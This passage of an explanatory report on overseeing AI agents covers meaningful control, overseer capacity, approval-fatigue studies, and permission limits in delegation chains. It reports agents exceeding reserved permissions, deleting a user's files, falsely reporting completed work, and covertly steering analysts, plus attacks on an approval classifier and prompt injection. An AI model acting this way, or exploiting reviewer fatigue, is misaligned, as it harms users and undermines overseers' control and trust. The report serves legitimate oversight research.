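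Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. Good results alone do not meet this requirement. One classifier told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it relied on the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The refund agent failed to meet the requirement in the coffee machine case, because its refunds did not change when the shop extended the returns period.

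Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to meet two demands. She must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and she must be able to understand that others may justifiably blame her for its behaviour. Nobody meets both demands if a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will judge when to use it, while the commanders accept that job but overestimate the weapon. The same would happen at the shop if the agent's supplier knew that it misreads long complaints but the head of customer service, who answers for refunds, did not.

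On this account, control does not require anyone to be close to the action in time or space. A manager who clicks "approve" 200 times a day without knowing what the agent relies on may have less control than a colleague who wrote its instructions last month and tested whether it follows them. Designers can improve tracking by simplifying the agent's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The shop could have customers select the purchase from a list, so the agent doesn't have to infer the date from a letter.

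People can have meaningful control of a system and still use it wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable partly for that reason. The definition also does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them. In the case of the refund agent, the shop's wish to save money can conflict with a customer's claim to fair treatment.

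### Oversight that begins before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues build on tracking, using a distinction between proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, and distal ones, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. For example, a self-driving car may brake and merge correctly but still fail to follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

Their main example is a secretary agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them, although the group head considers supervising students one of her main duties. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript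 to half a dozen people who each had a plausible reason to see it, and as a result confidential work circulates widely.

Approving every message would remove the reason for having the agent. Reviewing its work at intervals keeps the benefit but finds this sort of harm only after it has built up. Baum and colleagues conclude that part of the oversight has to be anticipatory. Before the agent starts, the principal writes a "normative agenda", a statement of the conditions under which the agent will work.

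The agenda has four kinds of content. Purposes state what the agent should pursue and what takes priority when aims conflict. Authorisation boundaries state which actions, data and contacts are open to it. Considerations are values and duties, such as the importance of supervising students, for it to weigh where the rules do not settle a case. Escalation triggers are conditions for escalating, such as great uncertainty or a drift in the agent's decisions, and they connect the agenda to approval and monitoring. The refund agent's two spending limits are boundaries, and the rule about cases above €200 is a trigger. The shop has written down no considerations, but one might be that customers should not receive less because they write in a second language.

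Baum and colleagues want the agenda to contain reasons that allow exceptions rather than a closed list of rules. The secretary agent may decline unsolicited media requests by default, but not when the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Much of the agenda's content comes from the principal's roles. For example, her institution already has a confidentiality policy, so she does not have to invent one.

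No principal can write all of this down at the start. After each period of work, she compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda. She may find commitments she had never stated, cases where the agenda did not specify which consideration takes priority, and grounds on which other people could object. This requires software that can represent such reasons, show patterns across many actions in a readable form, and adopt changes to the agenda without lengthy retraining. Baum and colleagues think that current systems do not seem to meet these requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until the systems do.

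The agenda did not prevent the harm to the students, who lost a week of supervision before a review found the problem and someone wrote the line that would have protected them. It did let the principal record the lesson so that the agent would apply it to every later request. That is a good reason to have an agenda where people can correct early mistakes. Nobody can undo the leak of a manuscript, so in that case an agenda helps only if its author foresaw the danger, and it would be safer to require approval before the agent forwards any unpublished work.

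A more general objection is that an agenda creates an illusion of control, because documents, inspection records and lists of revisions look like oversight even if they change nothing. Baum and colleagues accept that this can happen and call it "oversight theatre". They reply that three features of their approach make the illusion easier to recognise, though they concede that these don't prevent it. An agenda that gives reasons differs visibly from a compliance checklist, reading patterns of behaviour against the agenda differs from filing records, and the principal remains answerable for harm whether or not she went through the formal steps.

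The reply helps only if someone looks at it. The shop could easily test tracking by changing the returns period in a test copy of the agenda from 60 days to 30 and seeing whether the agent's refunds change. If they stay the same, that part of the agenda does not control the agent.

### What an effective overseer needs

Every form of oversight depends on the person who does it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The paper treats reducing risk as the main aim of oversight.

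Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer whose stop button is broken, or whom everyone ignores, has only a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access is knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, if so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist overseeing a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use the position to reject applicants of colour.

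Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person who also has fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately do not say how much of each condition a given job requires, so the conditions are more useful for finding what an overseer lacks than for certifying that she has enough.

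The conditions also show where each form of oversight is likely to fail. Someone who reviews payments afterwards may know what went wrong but have no power to recover the money. A manager who approves cases needs to know more than the agent's recommendation and to stay attentive as the requests add up. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that constant requests for permission tire people until they stop reading what they approve, and that long use of automation weakens the skills oversight requires.

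Employers influence all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfair results from the software, two duties that can conflict. A refund manager whose bonus depended on low refunds would face a similar conflict. Requiring a report for every override may encourage care, but it may also discourage overseers from overriding the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends designing the job to be motivating and satisfying, which may improve overseers' intentions.

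### How many decisions one person can oversee

In management research, span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, asking how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The answer varies with the goal, the field and how much reliability the organisation is willing to pay for.

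For the refund agent, counting decisions is more useful than counting agents. Reading a complaint takes two minutes, but suppose that comparing the agent's decision with the order, the courier's record and the returns policy brings the total to four. Reviewing all 600 daily decisions would then take 40 hours, or five people working eight hours each. One person could check 120 decisions, or 20%. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the agent makes 12 errors a day, and one person checking at random would see an average of 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 of them. The other 9.6 would go through, even if the reviewer recognised every error in the sample.

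If a reviewer randomly checks a fixed number of cases, the share of errors he catches falls as the agent's workload grows. If complaints doubled to 1,200, he would still check 120 and find 2.4 errors on average, but the total number of errors would rise from 12 to 24, so the share he catches would fall from 20% to 10%. His own working day would look the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents outpace their overseers, and warns that it can go unnoticed long before any specific failure.

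Escalated cases take time away from checking the agent's own decisions. If the agent hands over 30 cases and each takes four minutes, the manager has six hours left and can check only 90 others. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats overseeing many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. If the shop lowered the €200 threshold, the manager would decide more cases himself but have time to check fewer of the rest.

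The reviewer can reach more errors by checking the riskiest decisions first. In one test, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found 55% of the harmed candidates by reviewing the 5% of decisions with the highest bias scores, while random review found 6%. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied learned risk scores to judgements from evaluations of language models, and reviewing 20% of them found 61% to 76% of the target cases. If the shop could rank refunds equally well, its 120 checks would reach about 7 to 9 of the 12 errors.

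Risk is not the only thing that matters, since a reviewer may be unable to correct an error even when he suspects one. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose the score

priority = (*r* × *c* × *h*) / *q*

where *r* is the risk that the item is wrong, *c* how readily someone can correct it, *h* the harm it would do and *q* the cost of reviewing it. Suppose a €150 refund for a broken vase has a 30% chance of being wrong, but ten minutes of work would establish the truth only one time in ten. Its priority is 0.3 × 0.1 × 150 / 10 = 0.45. A €90 refund for a late return has a 10% chance of being wrong, and two minutes with the order record would settle nine such cases in ten. Its priority is 0.1 × 0.9 × 90 / 2 = 4.05, so the reviewer should take it first.

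Park and colleagues compared ways of ranking answers for review, using 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. When 20% of the answers were reviewed, ranking by risk alone left 88% of the errors uncorrected, compared with 72% for ranking by risk, harm and ease of correction together. The improvement came from errors with an obvious fix, such as wrong numbers. None of the answers that overstated the scope of the evidence reached the reviewer.

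A ranking can therefore hide a whole class of errors, and it also distorts the estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If the reviewer finds 9 errors in 120 risky cases, the error rate among them is 7.5%, although the agent's rate across all cases is 2%. The US Internal Revenue Service deals with this by auditing suspicious tax returns to recover money and separately auditing about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax people underpay. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested ways of combining the two kinds of selection on past audit data. Selecting only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment gave substantially biased estimates, and adding even a small random share greatly reduced the bias.

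*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) likewise recommends some random full reviews alongside targeted ones, because AI errors tend to repeat across cases and can go unexamined. The shop could spend 100 of its daily checks on risky cases and 20 on random ones. Over 30 days, the random checks would cover 600 decisions, including about 12 errors. The estimated error rate would have a margin of error of roughly 1.1 percentage points, small enough to reveal if a model update raised the rate from 2% to 5%.

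When errors repeat, checking even a modest sample can reveal their cause. If all 12 of a day's errors came from one outdated policy, 120 random checks would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of catching at least one. The reviewer could then correct the instructions and search the records for the other cases, which is worth more to the shop than the individual corrections. If two minutes of the reviewer's time cost €1, a day of checking costs €240, while correcting 2.4 errors of €20 each saves €48 and correcting 9 saves €180. On these figures, the review pays for itself only if it prevents later errors. The shop still owes the difference to any customer who received too little, whatever it costs to find her.

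## How well do people supervise agents in practice?

If the shop's manager checks 120 refunds a day, the shop relies on him to spot the wrong ones. Experiments suggest that people who supervise agents often miss visible errors, and may miss more as the number of requests grows. Most of this evidence concerns programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### Automation bias before AI agents

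Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the wider concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", one of which is that the people who must step in when a machine fails lose their skills. Later research found that people monitor a reliable system less closely and can lose track of what it is doing.

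Even before agents asked for permission, few people read or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app, according to studies cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). The studies also found that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

Ben Green applied this kind of evidence to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking such policies expect of them, so requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

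### A dangerous command among routine requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automated classifier that checks each action before the agent carries it out, and published its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

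To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran even if the tester approved it.

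The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little to the check.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the effect of constant requests that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have included more who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers let through about five out of six dangerous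 commands early in a session.

The test may exaggerate how careless programmers are at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also makes the product and chose the comparison. Zhu and Cai (2026) write in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that companies' own evidence typically lacks independent replication, complete denominators and fair comparison, among other things.

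This comparison may be unfair to programmers, because a clearly dangerous command is probably the easiest kind for a classifier to recognise. A programmer's main advantage is knowing what she meant the agent to do, which matters more when a command is dangerous only in context. The 89% is also hard to interpret without the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's earlier figures from real use, in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones.

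Even so, to match the automated check, programmers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands in their own work as the testers did. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted in his commentary on the launch (2026) that constant requests for approval do not keep people safe. He also pointed out that the check had missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he noted that an outside researcher had since reported a successful attack on the check.

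### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

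These percentages do not measure how often harm occurred across all sessions. If people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automated ones, about 6 manual sessions and 7 automated ones would be seriously harmful, so the apparent advantage would disappear.

The users also chose their own mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more high-stakes work, however well people supervise it. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the controlled study, in which the testers and the check judged the same commands.

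### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to the August article. A high approval rate does not prove that users weren't reading the prompts, because if only 3 requests in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%.

People's settings are better evidence that they find permission requests burdensome. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About 43% of users, a group that overlaps with the 62%, had set rules that let the agent run programs such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it run nearly any code.

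Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

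These are self-reports, and some people probably overestimate how carefully they read. About three-quarters said they paid more attention when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided the request makes the danger clear.

People often supervise agents poorly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review were a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so reading such a request more carefully would not help much.

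Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, consider fatigue a core vulnerability of approval. It also cites Google DeepMind researchers who expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Sending more cases to a reviewer whose attention runs out can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this in a model of a reviewer who tires, but does not test real reviewers. Suppose again that 12 of the refund agent's 600 daily decisions are wrong, and that the manager, like the testers, catches 17% of the errors in his first 50 cases and 5% after that. If he reads all 600, the first 50 will contain one error on average and the rest will contain 11, so he will catch 0.17 + 0.55 = 0.72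 errors. If software instead sends him only the 50 riskiest cases, and these contain 6 errors, he will catch more, 6 × 0.17 = 1.02.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers between tasks, including some done without AI, and not giving oversight to anyone who benefits from approval. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, a test that an organisation can run itself.

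### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they are more willing to object when reviewing a plan.

A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. The user can compare it with what she wants, which no classifier can identify as well as she can. A single command usually raises the technical question of whether a line of code is safe. Software can answer many such questions without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. This suggests that people should judge aims, methods and the few steps with serious consequences, while automated checks and hard limits handle routine commands.

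People already divide the work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do and the agent made most decisions about how to do it.

However, the 39% does not show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans, since a user may reject a plan just because she prefers another design. The August study hid a dangerous command among routine ones, but nobody has published a similar test that hides a harmful step in a plan. Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) classified 11.5% of user-reported failures as departures from the expected course of work, often an agreed plan. Users who approve a plan therefore also need a way to compare the agent's later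 actions with it.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used two sources of data. Records from Claude Code show whole sessions, so Anthropic could see when people stepped in. Records from its public interface, which other companies use to build agents on its models, cover many more kinds of work, but only as isolated tool calls, such as one database query or one email.

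| Measure | Lower experience or complexity | Higher experience or complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% at around 10 sessions | About 9% for more experienced users |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks | 67% on complex tasks |

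A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

Anthropic attributes the first two rows to experienced users switching from approving each action to monitoring, where they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two rates do not measure how well users monitor. Someone who approves every action can refuse one without interrupting, so she would probably interrupt more once she stopped approving, even if her attention stayed the same. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

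Users also interrupt agents for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. An interruption can therefore be part of ordinary collaboration as well as a response to a problem. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code itself stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

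The figures for tool calls are estimates by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which read the context of each call and judged whether a person was involved. Anthropic's researchers checked its answers and found that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 87% and 67% are therefore upper limits. Some human review may still happen later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

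Claude also judged 0.8% of actions irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls in the sample. The share is low partly because almost half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test a change before release and undo it afterwards. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so the refund agent would take at least one irreversible action in nearly every case.

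Approval defaults have changed since the study. In February, Claude Code users who approved nothing by hand had usually chosen to turn approval off. Since August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started with the automated check, unless the user had already chosen another default. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. A rise in sessions without manual approval would now be weaker evidence of users' trust, because many people will have kept the default.

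### Errors that look like success

A dangerous command is visible in the request, but supervisors also have to find errors in finished work that looks correct. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who could program in Python, each of whom completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made an automatic test fail, and in two it contained a "silent" error that the test did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

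Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers had a success rate of 57%, compared with 17% for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

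A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants found a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after a failed test, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group is too small to give a reliable rate, but the pattern suggests that a mostly reliable agent is hard to supervise because each success gives people a reason to check less. Confidence is also a poor guide to which work needs a second review.

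Mittal and colleagues studied the same problem using 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, published between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model, checked against human annotators, identified 4,367 posts that described an agent not doing what its user expected. The researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories, including ignoring instructions, continuing without making progress and reporting work that the agent had not done. The share of failures that involved ignoring instructions, plans or changed circumstances fell from 31% to 21% over the period, while the share that involved wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time rose.

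In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users each read scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated more serious failures as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Bypassing a security control had the highest average severity, 4.2 out of 5. The average was 1.8 for an agent wrongly reporting which tools it had.

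These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, so they do not measure how often people would catch each failure. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. The Reddit posts have a similar limitation because they cover only failures that users noticed. Most of the communities focused on coding or running models, and 45% of the participants were software engineers.

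The study also gives a reason not to rely on supervisors' memories. Before seeing the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of the kind under study. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that category said they had experienced it. A shop that asked its manager each month what had gone wrong would probably get a very incomplete list.

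### Supervision outside coding

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

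One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. This group had far fewer requests to read but blocked no more of the seven (53.9%). Fewer requests therefore do not guarantee stricter decisions, at least in a session that lasted about 11 minutes and gave people little time to tire.

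A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group. The main reason was that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant proposed an action, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about.

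Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, but a traveller may be glad that her assistant called the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group allowed. She has less obvious reason to welcome a public post saying that she is away from home, which 21% of the first group and 48% of those asked in the third group allowed. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and the study put nobody's real money or messages at risk.

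*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a study in which people rarely noticed when someone had compromised an agent to deceive them. In another study, overseeing an agent that operated a screen helped people avoid manipulative designs, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental workload.

An agent can also influence the judgement of the person supervising it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for farms. They had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly instructed each agent to argue for one randomly chosen option without distorting the data. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50%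 expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said explicitly that the arguments came from the AI. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Both options were defensible, so following a good argument was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers had also set the agents up to persuade, which an ordinary agent might do less. The effect on the final recommendation was weaker, with 54% recommending that the programme be expanded when the agent favoured it and 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance in the main analysis.

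The manager is in a similar position when the refund agent recommends €300 for a damaged table. If he wrote down his own figure before reading the recommendation, he could at least see how often the agent changes his mind. His decision still might not be independent, since the analysts gave up most of their stated preferences when the agent argued against them.

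## What happens when agents delegate to other agents?

The refund agent can delegate the payment to another agent. Suppose the shop also runs a payment agent, which pays customers when the refund agent asks and passes each transfer to an agent at the payment provider. This delegation chain has three links: from the shop to the refund agent, from the refund agent to the payment agent, and from the payment agent to the provider's agent.

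### What a handover can lose

A shop might use AI agents to refund a customer €150 for a broken vase. It wants to treat customers fairly and to refund only the card used for the purchase. The purpose can get lost if the shop gives the refund agent its returns rules without explaining what they are for. The refund agent may then tell the payment agent to "pay this customer €150" and leave out the limit about the card. The payment agent may log in with its own credentials, so the provider's agent can identify the program making the request but not whom it is acting for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "transitive delegation problem": the system can verify who sent the request, but nothing connects the request to the original permission. OAuth, the usual standard for giving an app limited access to an account, handles a single handover well. For longer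 chains, *AI Identity* (2026) found that no system in commercial use could establish who had authorised the final action.

The record can break at any handoff between agents, for instance if the three agents log the refund under different case numbers. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) split protected records among teams of agents. In 19 of the 168 runs where the records were split most widely, every piece was still available, but the reviewing software could not tell which record the pieces belonged to.

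*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of how such losses add up. If each handover loses a share *ε* of the principal's intent, the share lost after *k* handovers is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*

If *ε* is 3%, the shop's chain would lose 8.7% and a chain of ten handovers would lose 26.3%. These figures assume both the 3% rate and that every handover loses the same share.

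Measurements, however, suggest that agents overstep their authority more often when they work in hierarchies. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for her own approval. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter might also have a tool that could fax it. Nobody attacked or tried to trick the systems. Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks and networks of equal agents in 0.7%, but hierarchies, in which supervising agents hand work down to others, did so in 11.7%. The rate in hierarchies rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Hierarchies also completed 97.1% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the other two arrangements, which gives companies a reason to use them.

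More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handover between agents, however deep the hierarchy was. Extra levels mostly added agents that could act without those limits. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, supervised workers running the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano, hierarchies took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% when every agent ran Sol and about 9% when every agent ran Nano. Tests of either model alone would not have predicted this result. Sol often dropped the limits when it restated a task but rarely overstepped them as a worker, whereas Nano overstepped them more often.

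Xu and colleagues connect their findings to an incident in July 2026, when a user asked an OpenAI coding agent to clean up one project folder and a subagent deleted most of the home directory. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said the model mishandled a variable that points to that directory while running with full access and no sandbox. That explanation suggests excessive permissions at least as much as a limit lost when one agent delegated to another.

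### Six types of delegation

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) sets out what authority one agent may pass to another. It distinguishes six types of delegation and treats each as a contract whose terms software checks whenever the agent acts.

| Type | What it permits | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | The payment agent may do whatever the refund agent may |
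| Scoped | Only some actions or resources | It may pay refunds but not read complaints |
| Conditional | Action only while a condition holds | It may pay only if nobody has refunded the order already |
| Temporal | Action only within a set period | It may pay within the next ten minutes |
| Depth-bounded | A fixed number of further handovers | It may not pass the payment on |
| Group | Action only if several principals agree | It may pay €2,000 if the manager and the finance department both approve |

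A delegation can combine several types, and its scope should narrow each time an agent passes it on. Ibrahim and Li call this attenuation.

The system stores people, agents, delegations and resources as a network of relationships. Before an agent can open a file, for example, the software checks for a person with permission to open it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person to the agent, and an active session that places the agent in the right part of the organisation. If any is missing, the agent gets no access. When a delegation expires or is withdrawn, the agent that received it and every agent further down the chain lose access, unless another valid chain reaches them. In a test with about 786,000 relationships, the median check time stayed below 7 milliseconds, which is fast enough for everyday use.

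### Which permissions the refund agent may pass on

For the vase, the refund agent should give the payment agent only what this one payment requires.

| Permission | Refund agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read complaints and orders | Yes | Case number and card reference only |
| Decide the amount | Up to €200 a case | No |
| Pay | Up to €200 a case and €10,000 a day | €150, once, to the original card, within ten minutes |
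| Email customers | Yes | No |
| Delegate further | Two more handovers | One more, to the provider's agent |

This chain needs a depth bound of 2, because a bound of 1 would let the refund agent call the payment agent but would not let the payment agent call the provider's agent. If a customer claims €350 for a damaged table, the refund agent cannot authorise the payment because it cannot pass on authority it doesn't have, so the manager has to issue a separate delegation.

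Narrow grants also limit the damage from malicious instructions. In one of Ibrahim and Li's examples, a document contains an instruction to push a company's code into live use. The agent reading it may be deceived, but it has permission only to read, so the attempt fails. Likewise, the refund agent could not send €900 to a stranger's account even if a complaint persuaded it to try. It could still be persuaded to pay €150 for an undamaged vase, since that payment is within its authority.

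### What counts as narrower

Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent in their system can gain access that no human in its chain has. They do not prove that each delegation is narrower than the one before, because what counts as narrower depends on the domain. The order is obvious for a document in a folder in a workspace. But permission to pay €100 to any account is not clearly narrower than permission to pay €200 to the original card, because the amount is smaller but the choice of recipients is wider. Ibrahim and Li leave such orderings to whoever writes the policy, so someone at the shop has to decide whether the refund agent may turn one permission into the other.

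The core model also leaves out depth bounds and group approval, although designers can add them. The system assumes a central authority that checks every action and that all the agents can consult. The shop could arrange this for its own two agents, but perhaps not for the provider's.

Permission to spend also differs from permission to read. Two agents can read the same file without using it up, but all payments draw on the same €10,000 a day, so the shop's running total has to include spending by every agent in the chain. Information can also accumulate across agents. Zhang and colleagues tested software on 480 prohibited uses of a protected record that agents had reassembled from fragments. The software let through 413 when it checked each agent's contribution separately and none when it checked the combined fragments. It allowed the same number of legitimate uses either way.

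Agents may also narrow authority too much. Xu and colleagues tested a defence in which each agent passed on a policy that it could tighten but never loosen. This eliminated unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required, because the delegating agents could not foresee what later agents would need. A second defence derived a policy from the user's original request, stored it outside the chain and checked every call against it. This defence let some unauthorised actions through but blocked at most 3.5% of required calls. These results give the shop a good reason to check each payment against its own written limits rather than rely only on what the refund agent passed on.

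### The zone of indifference

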